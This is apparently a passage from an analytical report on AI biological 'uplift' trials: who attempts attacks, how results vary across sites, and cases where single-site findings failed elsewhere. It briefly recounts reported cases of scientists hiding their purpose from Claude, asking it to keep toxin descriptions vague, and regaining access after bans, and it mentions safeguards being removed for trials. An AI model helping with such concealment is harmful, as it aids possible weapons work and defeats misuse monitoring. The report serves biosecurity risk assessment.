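A better argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 200 million adults without biological training and 100,000 biologists with doctorates, and one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. That makes 200 untrained attackers and, on average, 0.1 expert attackers. If AI raised the untrained attackers' chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, it would add 0.02 successful attacks. To add as many successful attacks by experts, it would have to raise their chance of success by 20 percentage points.

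One argument for studying people with partial expertise instead is that they are also numerous. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, according to figures Jia and colleagues cite. Twenty years at that rate would produce about 2.6 million graduates, of whom 2.6 would attempt an attack under the same assumption. AI would need to raise their chance of success by only about 0.8 percentage points to add 0.02 successful attacks. If novices still can't complete one of the necessary steps, AI adds no successful attacks by novices, however many of them there are.

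The assumption that intent is equally common in every group is also doubtful. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programs relied on members with scientific training, and the FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefense researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Trained people do sometimes become attackers, but two cases are too few to estimate how often.

The other main argument for studying people with partial expertise is that they probably benefit from a better model before novices do, because they can recognize good advice and may be stuck on only one or two problems. A developer that waits for a trial to show uplift in novices may therefore get its warning too late.

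Defenders of novice trials can argue that uplift to trained biologists is a useful warning only if novices tend to gain uplift later. A model might speed up trained biologists for years without making up for a novice's lack of hands-on skill. Almost any good research tool helps trained biologists, so a threshold based on their uplift alone could also restrict models that add little danger.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because Gupta and colleagues excluded complete beginners from their biological trial and the other side is mostly concerned about people with gaps in their knowledge, not leading specialists. They mainly disagree about whether to include people who have finished a degree. The numerical argument supports including graduates unless they gain very little, and only a trial that includes them could show how much they gain.

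### Who actually tries?

Past plots suggest that most attackers fall far short of causing mass casualties. Gupta and colleagues cite a database that lists 89 biological plots by non-state actors who apparently intended to release an agent. Someone used an agent in 23 of them, and none caused 100 or more casualties. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 led to use and 11 caused at least 100 casualties. The database excludes undiscovered plots and state programs, and much of the record predates capable chatbots, so it is better evidence of how hard such attacks have been than of who might attempt one with AI.

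The five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report all involve working scientists, several of them with links to state institutions. One user had Claude draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. Another asked Claude to keep descriptions of toxins vague in progress reports. After Anthropic banned accounts connected to a reseller platform, the operator regained access within days.

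Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, and much of their work could also lead to medicines or vaccines. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, however, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, describes the users as state-sponsored biological weapons developers. The published details show that scientists hid who they were and did research with possible military uses, but not that they were building weapons.

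None of these users resembles the recruits in a novice trial. They are more like the PhD-level biologists in Anthropic's own trials, but they also have laboratories, colleagues and months of work. This supports testing skilled people, but given how Anthropic found and chose the cases, it does not show that skilled people are the most common attackers.

Anthropic writes that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable ones. It searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search that starts from state institutions will find professional scientists and miss lone novices. Anthropic also can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers, and users who hide their purpose well may never appear in its reports. It considers openly malicious requests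 a sign that a user is probably not very sophisticated.

The same report's cyber cases give more reason to worry about less skilled people. According to Anthropic, individuals sustained campaigns against many victims, and a year earlier those campaigns would have required many skilled operators. This is the company's judgment, not a comparison with a control group. The finding also may not apply to biology, because AI agents can carry out many steps of a cyberattack themselves, whereas a person still has to do most laboratory work.

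### The "even these participants" argument

If participants fail despite having a good laboratory and unrestricted AI, attackers in worse conditions should fail too, provided the participants were at least as well placed as the attackers in every respect that affects success. The participants' success rate with AI is then an upper limit on both the attackers' success rate and their uplift, because the gain from AI can't be larger than the success rate with AI. If 5% of better-placed participants succeed with AI, worse-placed attackers can gain at most 5 percentage points, apart from chance error in the 5% figure.

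The argument fails when applied directly to uplift. Experts may gain nothing from AI on a task they can all complete without it, while novices gain a great deal. A finding that experts got no uplift therefore doesn't rule out large uplift for novices.

Trial participants are seldom better placed than real attackers in every respect. The Cambridge participants had a good laboratory and no need for secrecy, but they had only eight weeks, no outside help and mid-2025 models. The 5.2% success rate is therefore not an upper limit for an attacker with a year to work, a trained friend and a 2026 model. It is a rough upper limit for similar novices with the same models, no more time or help, and worse equipment, but they are not the attackers who cause most concern.

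The argument must hold for the most capable attackers as well as the average one. Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, though most did not. If a larger share of attackers are like those four, more of them will succeed, even if the average attacker has worse equipment.

People also argue in reverse that if novices succeeded with AI, trained people could too. This is usually right about success. If 60% of novices complete a task with AI, trained people with the same AI and equipment should do at least as well. But trained people might have done equally well without AI, so their uplift could still be zero.

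## How much do effects vary when the same experiment is run at many sites?

Even with the same kinds of recruits, a trial could give different results in different places. Medical researchers often run one trial at several hospitals or clinics, called centers, under a common protocol. Islam and Bangdiwala (2024) point out in *Accounting for center-level effects in multicenter randomized controlled trials* that centers can still differ in their participants, policies, practices and investigators' experience. Experiments repeated at many sites show how much such differences can change an effect. None of the eight uplift trials compared earlier repeated another's protocol at a new site, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

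### Separating real variation from chance

Results from different sites would differ a little even if the true effect were the same everywhere, because each site tests a limited number of people. To find out whether the true effect varies, researchers compare the spread of the results with the spread that chance alone would produce.

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, compared the results of 111 randomized trials of a program by the US company Opower, involving 8.6 million households. Electric utilities mailed households reports that compared their electricity use with their neighbors' and gave tips for saving energy. On average, the reports reduced electricity use by 1.31% in the first year, but the estimates for individual sites ranged from 0.50% to 2.63%.

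These estimates had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. The average standard error, which measures the chance error in one site's estimate, was only 0.18 points. The variance of the estimates is roughly the variance of the true effects plus the variance due to chance:

*0.45² ≈ τ² + 0.18², so τ ≈ √(0.2025 − 0.0324) ≈ 0.41 percentage points*

Tau (τ) is the standard deviation of true effects across sites. If those effects are normally distributed, about two-thirds of sites have a true effect within one τ of the average, and about 95% are within two.

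For ratios, researchers calculate tau on the logarithmic scale. A tau of 0.3 means that a typical site's ratio differs from the average by a factor of about 1.35 (*e*^0.3). *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* (Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting this factor because it is easier to interpret. One of the paper's examples is a set of 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. On average, the vaccine roughly halved the risk (risk ratio 0.49, 95% interval 0.34 to 0.70). The factor was 1.75, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.56. If the average ratio is 0.5, then 95% of sites have a true ratio between 0.16, which is excellent protection, and 1.53, which is an increase in risk.

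### The range for a new site

A confidence interval for the average effect doesn't show this variation. With so many Opower trials, the interval for the average saving runs only from about 1.2% to 1.4%, yet many individual sites fall outside it. A utility that is deciding whether to adopt the program needs a prediction interval, the range that should contain the true effect at a new site. The usual formula comes from *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009):

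*prediction interval = average effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)*

SE is the standard error of the average effect. The multiplier *t*, which allows for uncertainty in tau, comes from a t distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, where *k* is the number of sites. For Opower, the interval is 1.31 ± 1.98 × √(0.41² + 0.04²), or about 0.5% to 2.1%. More sites would reduce SE but not tau, so the interval would barely narrow.

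The multiplier is about 2 for many sites, 2.3 for ten, 4.3 for four and 12.7 for three. The formula is undefined for one or two sites.

A prediction interval based on a few sites is also less dependable than its 95% label suggests. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) tested the available methods in simulations (*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*). With few studies, most intervals covered nearly all of the true effects, but some covered far fewer. The 95% is only an average over many meta-analyses, so it doesn't give the coverage of any particular published interval.

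### Short psychology experiments

The best evidence that sites may not matter much comes from psychology. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 published experiments with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half of the samples took part in each experiment. Every site followed the same protocol, which other researchers had reviewed in advance.

Effects varied more between experiments than between samples or settings of the same experiment. They differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies and people elsewhere. The first Many Labs project, published in 2014, had reached a similar conclusion after repeating 13 experiments with 36 samples.

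These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to generalize from one site, but the effects may have been consistent partly because some treatments did nothing at any site, which left no effect to vary. Only 15 of the 28 experiments in *Many Labs 2* produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Consistency among the experiments that did find an effect is therefore the most relevant to uplift.

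The project also shows that little variation between sites doesn't make an original result trustworthy. Almost half of the original findings did not hold up, even though the repeats largely agreed with one another. In those cases, the likely problem was the original study itself rather than its location.

### Loans and other development programs

Results from development programs are more mixed. *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2015) combined seven randomized trials of microcredit, or small loans to poor households. The trials were run in different countries, with different lenders and loan terms, and reported different results.

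Meager used a statistical model that pulls each site's estimate toward the common average, and pulls harder when the differences between sites look like chance. This pooling averaged about 60%, on a scale from 0% (one site's results provide no information about another) to 100% (all sites have the same true effect). Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore chance, and a result from one site was a reasonable but imperfect guide to the others. The effect of access to loans was probably positive but small, and Meager could not rule out a negative one.

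Almost all of the real variation came from the 27% of households that had run a business before the loans became available. Effects also tended to be larger where interest rates were lower and loans smaller. Differences in study design had little connection with the results. With only seven sites, these patterns could easily be accidental. If laboratory experience plays a similar role in uplift trials, much of the variation between sites might come from who takes part, and researchers could correct for it by reweighting participants.

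The economist Eva Vivalt collected hundreds of evaluations of many kinds of development programs and found that effects varied a great deal. Government-run programs had smaller effects than those run by academics or nongovernmental organizations, even after Vivalt accounted for sample size. This suggests that the same program can work less well when a different organization runs it. Meager criticizes a 2016 version of Vivalt's analysis for not separating chance error from real variation in the microcredit results. The two findings are still compatible, because effects could vary modestly for microcredit and much more for other programs.

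With several trials, researchers can also partially test an assumption behind reweighting, which they can't do with only one. If people with the same recorded characteristics gain equally everywhere, as the assumption states, their results should match across trials. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues, 2020) explains that a clear mismatch shows the assumption is false for at least some of the trials. A match, however, doesn't prove that the assumption holds in the target population.

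### When the early sites are unusual

Repeating an experiment at more sites helps less if those sites are unusual. Allcott used data on 508,295 households from Opower's first ten trials to predict the average effect at the next 101 sites. He adjusted for household characteristics both by reweighting and with a linear model that predicted how the effect would change.

The true average at the later sites was 1.26%. Reweighting overestimated it by 0.41 percentage points, or about a third, and the linear model by 0.66 points, or about half. If the program had expanded nationwide, these errors would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

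The linear adjustment was worse than no adjustment. Homes with electric heating saved more energy, and the later sites had more of them, so the model predicted a larger effect than the average of about 1.7% in the first ten trials. But the later sites also differed in ways that the household data did not capture, so exchangeability between trial and target failed even with ten trials and half a million households.

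Allcott traced the error to differences between the sites that joined early and those that joined later. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas adopted the program sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities began with heavy electricity users, who had more to save, and expanded to other customers later. For-profit utilities tended to join late and had smaller effects, perhaps because customers paid less attention to information from them.

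This is site selection bias, which occurs when the sites that run a trial have systematically different effects from the sites where people want to apply the result. It can arise without bad faith, because it makes sense to start a program where it is likely to work best. In an even earlier experiment, researchers delivered energy comparisons by hand to about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb and found effects three to six times as large as those in Opower's first ten trials.

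Small trials can miss differences like these. Researchers evaluating a US job training program in the 1980s approached 200 sites, and 16 agreed to take part. The sites averaged about 270 people each, more than any site in a published laboratory trial of uplift, yet the data could not rule out that the program had the same effect at all 16.

Organizations that run uplift trials are unlikely to be typical either. They tend to have good equipment and staff who know a lot about AI, and AI companies sometimes help them remove safeguards. Opower's experience is a good reason to expect some bias in early uplift trials, but it doesn't show the direction of that bias.

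### Do single-center medical trials find larger effects?

Medical researchers have compared single-center trials with multicenter trials of similar treatments. *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool*, a review of what makes trials reliable, combines two of these comparisons, by Dechartres and colleagues (2011) and Bafeta and colleagues (2012). Single-center trials found larger benefits, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.78 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.91). For example, if a multicenter trial finds that a drug reduces the odds of death by 20% (an odds ratio of 0.80), a similar single-center trial would typically give an odds ratio of 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.62, a reduction of 38%.

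Later evidence is similar but less consistent. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 80 studies of how trials' features relate to their results. Five of these compared single-center with multicenter trials on yes-or-no outcomes. Single-center trials had larger effects in four of the five, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

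Single-center trials may find larger effects because they are usually smaller. All five studies that examined trial size for yes-or-no outcomes found larger effects in small trials, and the difference was significant in four. Reviewers disagree about whether size explains the whole gap. According to *The evolution of assessing bias in Cochrane systematic reviews of interventions*, single-center trials still had significantly larger effects after researchers controlled for sample size. But the review that calculated the ratio of 0.78 reports that the difference in Bafeta's study was no longer significant after such an adjustment. The question is hard to settle because few large single-center trials exist to compare with large multicenter ones.

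Publication bias probably contributes too, because selective publication exaggerates the results of small trials most. Wang and colleagues found three studies that compared published trials with unpublished or informally published ones. The published trials had larger effects in all three studies, and the difference was significant in two. A multicenter trial may also be harder to leave unpublished, because many people have worked on it.

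Some of the gap could be real, since a single center may run a trial because its staff are unusually skilled at the treatment. Allcott found that US hospitals that had hosted clinical trials were larger than those that had not, had more advanced technology and lost fewer patients to heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. However, they also had higher rates of some complications. This comparison covers trial hospitals in general, so it doesn't show that such differences explain the single-center results.

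Real variation between centers can also produce misleading results, even when the centers are equally skilled. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* points out that a treatment with no effect on average may still help at the one center that tests it. If the average effect is zero and tau is as large as the trial's standard error, a single-center trial would find a statistically significant effect about 17% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. Even when the effect is real at that center, the result would be a false positive for the population as a whole.

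For uplift, the medical evidence is mainly a warning about striking results from small trials, such as Anthropic's 2025 result for Claude Opus 4. It is less relevant to the Cambridge trial, which was much larger and whose organizers published a primary result that was not significant. Because the medical evidence compares average effects, it can't provide a value for tau.

### AI tools in different companies

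Workplace trials of AI tools are closer to uplift trials because they also measure how much AI helps people with their tasks. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed trials at three companies that gave randomly chosen software developers access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in 2022 and 2023. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, units of finished work that developers submit for review.

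| Company | Developers | Estimated change in weekly pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | 320 | +18% | 19 points |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | +54% | 43 points |
| All three combined | 5,120 | +26% | 10 points |

(The published analysis counts 4,867 developers in all, slightly fewer than the total of the three samples.)

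The abstract of the published version notes that "results vary across experiments." The three estimates range from 18% to 54%, but chance could easily explain this. Cochran's Q, a standard measure of disagreement between trials, averages 2 for three trials with the same true effect. Here it is about 0.6, so the estimates differ less than they usually would by chance alone.

Copilot may still have helped more at some of the three companies than at others, because the standard errors are so large that real differences of 10 or 20 points would be nearly impossible to detect. Mátrai and colleagues recommend assuming that some variation remains even when the estimated tau is zero. But in the same trials, the number of times developers compiled their code rose by 23% at Microsoft and 92% at Accenture, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Since Cui and colleagues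 measured several outcomes, one such gap is suggestive but not conclusive.

Accenture also ran an earlier trial but abandoned it after a layoff affected 42% of participants. The estimated effect on pull requests was −39%, with a standard error of 37 points. Including this trial reduces the combined estimate from 26% to 21%. The poor data were a good reason to leave it out of the main analysis, but it shows how a local event can ruin a trial at one site.

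These figures all estimate the effect on developers who adopted Copilot because of the trial. An uplift trial normally measures the effect of access, whether or not people use the tool. The effect of access can vary more between sites, because the share of people who use the tool also varies. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails months later raised the figure to 42.5%. Accenture provided training and asked managers to encourage adoption, and over 60% of its developers signed up within a month or two. If using Copilot raised output by 26% at both companies, access would raise it by about 11% where 42.5% of people used it and by 16% where 60% did.

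A larger trial shows how much use of an AI tool can depend on the workplace. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large companies. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Workers with access used it in an average of 6.3% of weeks at the company with the lowest use and 75% at the company with the highest. An average company had about 54 workers with access, so chance would usually move a company's figure by only about 4 percentage points.

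The company people worked for explained 25.6% of the variation in their use of the AI tool, compared with 11.8% for their earlier work habits and less than 5% for their industry. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management caused the differences between companies, but had no data on either. They also didn't report the tool's effect on work separately for each company. The trial is therefore strong evidence that use of the same AI tool varies between sites, but only indirect evidence that its benefits vary.

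### Applying this to the Cambridge trial

Hong and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) for a typical laboratory task, but that range doesn't account for variation between sites. Researchers can't estimate tau, the standard deviation of true effects across sites, from a single site, so they must take it from other experiments.

On the logarithmic scale, the estimate is 0.35 and its standard error is about 0.32. Suppose tau is 0.3. If Cambridge is an average site, the range for a new site is

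*0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.3² + 0.32²) = −0.51 to 1.21*

Converting back to ratios gives 0.60 to 3.4. (The multiplier is 1.96 because the calculation assumes a value for tau instead of estimating it.)

But Cambridge may not be average. If it is a site drawn at random, its difference from the average adds another τ² under the square root, and the range widens to 0.50–4.0. The table shows how both ranges depend on τ.

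| Assumed tau | Range if Cambridge is an average site | Range if Cambridge is a random site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 to 2.8 | 0.71 to 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 to 3.4 | 0.50 to 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 to 4.6 | 0.31 to 6.5 |

A tau of 0.1 hardly matters because the trial's own uncertainty is much larger, but a tau of 0.5 matters a great deal, especially to someone worried about the worst case. If Cambridge is a random site, the probability that AI more than triples success at a new site rises from about 1% with no variation between sites to 8% with a tau of 0.3 and 17% with 0.5.

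The experiments described above could justify any of these values. The BCG trials had a tau of 0.56, but the vaccine also had a larger average effect than AI did in Cambridge. The BCG tau was about 79% of the vaccine's average effect on the logarithmic scale, and applying that proportion to the Cambridge effect of 0.35 gives a tau of 0.28. Opower's tau was about 31% of its average effect, which gives 0.11. Scaling tau to the average effect seems reasonable, since strong treatments have more room to vary. But it would imply almost no variation for a treatment with an average effect near zero, even if it helped at some sites and did harm at others.

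### Which experiments do uplift trials resemble?

Uplift trials are reasonably comparable to short psychology experiments, because researchers can use the same AI models, written instructions and scoring rules at every site. In a trial of written work, each participant sits at a computer for a few hours, and local staff have little to do. If it made little difference in Many Labs whether people took part in a laboratory or online, it may not matter much where someone uses a chatbot to answer biology questions.

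Opower is the best example of a highly standardized treatment whose effect still varied between sites. Households across the country received similar letters, yet the effect varied by about a third of its average. The people who received the letters and their circumstances differed from site to site. An identical chatbot could likewise be more useful to people with weaker search skills or less knowledge of the subject.

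The comparison between uplift trials and complex local programs is strongest for laboratory work. The Cambridge trial depended on equipment, supplies, safety training and rules that another organization would handle differently. The chatbot's advice also has to fit the lab's machines, as the Los Alamos team found. Copilot use varied between companies, which suggests that training and encouragement could change how much people benefit from the same model.

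A tau of perhaps 0.1 is therefore plausible for short written tasks with similar recruits. For laboratory trials, 0.3 to 0.5 is a safer assumption until researchers repeat one at another site. These values are judgments, not estimates, so anyone who uses a prediction interval for uplift should show how it changes with other values of tau.

Even a correct tau would apply only to sites like those it was estimated from. The 2009 paper that introduced the prediction interval limits it to new studies that are "sufficiently similar" to the existing ones, and Meager limits her conclusions to places that could plausibly have hosted a microcredit trial. A prediction interval for uplift could therefore cover another university or nonprofit laboratory with similar recruits, but not an attacker working in secret, because no organization could run a trial under those conditions.

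## When has policy built on one site's trial failed?

Hospitals and governments have sometimes adopted a treatment or program after one impressive trial, only to see worse results elsewhere. There are five main kinds of explanation:

- Chance or bias exaggerated the first result.
- The comparison group changed, for example because ordinary care had improved since the first trial.
- The people differed in ways that change the effect.
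- Delivery differed, meaning that staff elsewhere carried out the treatment in another way.
- The program had effects that appear only at scale, such as a shortage of qualified staff.

In the four cases below, several of these happened at once. The two medical cases began with a trial at a single hospital, and the two school cases began with trials in many schools within a single region or state.

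### Tight blood-sugar control in intensive care

Severely ill patients often have high blood sugar. In 2001, doctors in Leuven, Belgium, reported a trial of 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit. They gave half the patients enough insulin to keep their blood sugar between 4.4 and 6.1 mmol/L, roughly the normal range before breakfast, and allowed levels of about 10 to 11 mmol/L in the others. In the tightly controlled group, 7.2% died in the hospital, compared with 10.9% of the others, according to *International recommendations for glucose control in adult non diabetic critically ill patients*.

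Hospitals around the world adopted the practice. Treggiari, Karir and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Intensive insulin therapy and mortality in critically ill patients* that only one randomized trial had shown a clear benefit, and that most of its patients had just had heart surgery. Some specialists had doubted early on that the result would hold elsewhere. One of them, Rinaldo Bellomo, worked with an Australian and New Zealand research network that then ran a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR (*Critical care nutrition and the legacy of Rinaldo Bellomo*).

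In NICE-SUGAR, a trial of 6,104 patients published in 2009, 27.5% of those under tight blood sugar control died, compared with 24.9% of those under a more relaxed target. Severe hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, affected 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other group (*Sepsis as CNS-governed metabolic triage*). Hospitals then moved to a target of about 8 to 10 mmol/L.

Chance probably exaggerated the Leuven result somewhat, because hospitals tend to act on the most striking trials and luck helps to make a result striking. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. If tight control had the same effect in both trials, in percentage points, a gap this large would occur less than once in 1,000 times. (This comparison is rough, because the Leuven figures count deaths in the hospital and the NICE-SUGAR figures count deaths within 90 days.)

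The gap in blood sugar between the treatment groups had also changed. *Experimental and clinical evidences for glucose control in intensive care* gives the average morning blood sugar in each trial. The two groups differed by 2.8 mmol/L in Leuven but by only 1.5 in NICE-SUGAR. A smaller difference would shrink a benefit but wouldn't turn it into harm.

The patients differed too. In 2006, the Leuven team repeated its trial with 1,200 medical patients instead of surgical ones, using the same targets. Within 90 days, 35.9% of the patients under tight control and 37.7% of the others had died. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a benefit as large as the one in the first trial.

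The most plausible reason for the change from benefit to harm is that the two trials delivered treatment differently. The Leuven doctors aimed to give patients 200 to 260 grams of glucose a day through a vein, whereas NICE-SUGAR patients received about 24 grams. Insulin may have protected the Leuven patients from the effects of so much sugar. *Glycemic control in critically ill patients with or without diabetes* reports that critics also argue that NICE-SUGAR's methods of measuring blood sugar and giving insulin caused too much hypoglycemia. Neither trial randomly assigned patients to different kinds of feeding or measurement, so these explanations remain unproven.

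### Early goal-directed therapy for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2001, Emanuel Rivers and colleagues reported a trial of 263 patients with severe sepsis at one American hospital. For six hours, doctors used fluids, drugs and blood transfusions to reach fixed goals for blood pressure, for pressure in a large vein near the heart, and for oxygen in the blood returning to the heart. With this protocol, 44.3% of patients died, compared with 56.9% under usual care (*Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock*).

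The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes international treatment guidelines, adopted the same goals, according to *Advanced Hemodynamic Management in Patients with Septic Shock*. More than a decade after the first trial, three more trials tested the protocol: ProCESS in the United States, ARISE in Australia and New Zealand, and ProMISe in England. None found that it saved lives, and neither did a combined analysis of 3,723 of their patients at 138 centers (*Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock*).

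Other combined analyses had mixed results. *Early goal-directed resuscitation for patients with severe sepsis and septic shock* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) combined six trials with 4,336 patients and found no significant difference in deaths. An earlier analysis by Gu and colleagues found a benefit in seven trials that began treatment within six hours, but it did not include ARISE, and some of its trials used uncertain methods (*Early goal-directed therapy*).

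Rivers's trial had only 263 patients, so chance could have greatly inflated the benefit it reported. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in deaths runs from about 1 to 25 percentage points.

The best-supported explanation for the rest is that the comparison group changed. Under usual care, 56.9% of patients died in Rivers's trial but 18.9% died in ProCESS. Many patients in the later trials had received fluids before random assignment, so the protocol added less to their care. In the first six hours, patients on the protocol received 4.9 liters of fluid in Rivers's trial, 2.8 in ProCESS and 2.5 in ARISE. The guidelines may have contributed to this change, since doctors who had learned from them would already be giving part of the treatment to everyone.

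Rivers's patients may also have been sicker. They had more lactate in their blood, a sign that the body's tissues are short of oxygen. But patients on the protocol had nearly the same average score on a standard severity scale in Rivers's trial (21.4) and in ProCESS (20.8), and their death rate in ProCESS was less than half that in Rivers's trial. This suggests that care had improved as well.

The later trials therefore show that the protocol adds little to modern care, but they don't rule out that it helped in 2001 or would help in a hospital where usual care is still poor.

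### Contract teachers in Kenya

Contract teachers earn less than civil servants and work on short contracts, which schools can choose not to renew if the teaching is bad. A trial in western Kenya, run with a nongovernmental organization, had found that such teachers raised test scores. In 2009, the Kenyan government announced its own program, and researchers designed an experiment to test it first.

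In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 192 schools in all eight provinces to three equal groups. Each school in the first group received a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, each school in the second received one through the government, and schools in the third received none. The charity's teachers raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The government's teachers raised them by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

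Schools were randomly assigned to the charity or the government, and both groups were compared with the same schools, so differences between pupils can't easily explain the gap. If the gap is real, the most likely explanations are therefore delivery and scale.

It is uncertain whether the charity's schools gained more than the government's. The government's schools had higher scores before the experiment, and without an adjustment for this, the gains are similar, at 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the government. The adjustment is reasonable, and Bold and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tampered with the assignment. But the adjusted gap of 0.16 has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.35, which includes zero. A second method of adjustment gives a gap of 0.20, which is statistically significant.

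The government delivered the program less well than the charity did. Its teachers waited an average of three months for their pay, compared with two for the charity's teachers. 85% of the government's teachers worked in schools that had received a monitoring visit, compared with 96% of the charity's. Longer pay delays were associated with smaller gains in test scores. Differences in the teachers' education and qualifications did not seem to matter.

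Hiring contract teachers on a national scale caused a political problem. The government hired 18,000 of them in October 2010, four months after the experiment began. The teachers' union sued and later went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to give all 18,000 permanent jobs. Teachers in the government's part of the experiment may have expected the same, which would have weakened their incentive to teach well. About 38% of them thought the union represented their interests, compared with 15% of the charity's teachers. The gap in test scores was roughly half as large where teachers had no contact with the union or the 18,000 new hires. However, that contact was not randomly assigned, so other differences between schools could explain the smaller gap.

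The government expanded its program before the experiment had produced results, and Bold and colleagues had no data on how the 18,000 teachers performed. The experiment is evidence that government delivery can remove an effect, but it doesn't measure the national program. It also doesn't show that governments can't run such programs, since the government's schools gained about 0.5 standard deviations in the version that combined higher pay, central hiring and training for the parents and staff who oversaw the teacher. That figure is very uncertain because only four schools were assigned to that version, and the national program left out the training.

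### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

Tennessee's STAR experiment, which began in 1985, was unusually well designed. In each of 79 schools, researchers randomly assigned young children and their teachers to classes of 13 to 17 pupils or 22 to 25 pupils. The small classes raised test scores by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations (von Hippel and Wagner, *Does a successful randomized experiment lead to successful policy?*). Laws on class size then became popular in other states (Chingos, 2012, *Class size and student outcomes*).

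In 1996, California began paying schools to cut classes for young children from about 30 pupils to 20, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year. The state passed the law in the spring, and many classes were smaller by the fall. The program needed about 18,400 extra teachers and as many extra rooms in the first year. Schools hired many poorly qualified teachers and took over rooms used for other learning activities. In *Will Your Policy Work?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright cites the program as a policy that generally failed to improve results.

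The program's effect is hard to measure because California had no statewide tests before it began. In *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, Jepsen and Rivkin (2009) compared changes across schools, grades and years. They estimated that cutting a class by ten pupils raised scores by 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.06 in reading. These are standard deviations of school averages, which vary less than the individual pupils' scores used in STAR, so the gains would be even smaller on STAR's scale. Having a first-year teacher instead of a more experienced one lowered scores by almost the same amounts.

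Von Hippel and Wagner's conclusion that new teachers canceled the benefit doesn't follow for the state as a whole. Pupils who moved into a smaller class gained about nothing if they also got a first-year teacher, but still gained if they kept an experienced one. If the program had given first-year teachers to an extra 20% of pupils, the average loss in mathematics would be 0.02, leaving 0.08 of the 0.10 gain. Jepsen and Rivkin themselves write that inexperienced teachers offset some of the gains, mostly in the first few years and especially in schools with many poor and minority pupils.

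Scale also had a benefit that STAR could not have revealed. In *Estimating the Direct and Indirect Effects of Major Education Reforms*, Gilraine, Macartney and McMillan (2020) found that smaller classes drew pupils out of private schools, adding about 37,500 pupils to public schools in a given year. They estimate that smaller classes directly raised mathematics scores by 0.11 standard deviations, and that the change in who attended raised them by another 0.16. Some of the second gain came from the new pupils' own higher scores, but the researchers attribute most of it to these pupils' influence on their classmates. On these estimates, the program was worth its cost.

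California is therefore a disputed failure. The evidence for effects of scale, both harmful and helpful, is stronger than the evidence that small classes don't work for Californian children. The size of the cut is not an obvious explanation either, since going from 30 students to 20 is a one-third reduction, about the same as in STAR.

A trial's result can fail to carry over even within the same state. From 1989, Tennessee gave its 17 poorest districts money to cut classes to the size that STAR had tested. Von Hippel and Wagner found no sign of higher scores, and the districts may never have reduced their classes at all. If so, the policy failed because the schools did not deliver the treatment.

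### Results that did carry over

These cases are famous partly because something went wrong, so they can't show how often a result fails to hold at other sites. The previous section's comparison of single-center and multicenter trials is a better guide.

Two of the cases also include a success. The effect of contract teachers hired through a charity carried over from western Kenya to schools in every province. Bold and colleagues estimated yearly gains per pupil of about 0.19 standard deviations in the earlier trial and 0.25 in their own. The comparison is approximate because it assumes that gains grow steadily over time. World Vision had little experience with programs inside schools, so the first result is less likely to have depended on an unusually expert organization.

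The direct effect of small classes also appeared in other places. Jepsen and Rivkin cite studies from Israel and Texas that found higher achievement in smaller classes when teacher quality and other factors stayed the same. A Connecticut study found no effect, which they attribute to problems with its data. In both cases, the effect of the treatment itself carried over under good conditions, but the effect of a policy also depends on whether those conditions are present.

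### Causal roles and support factors

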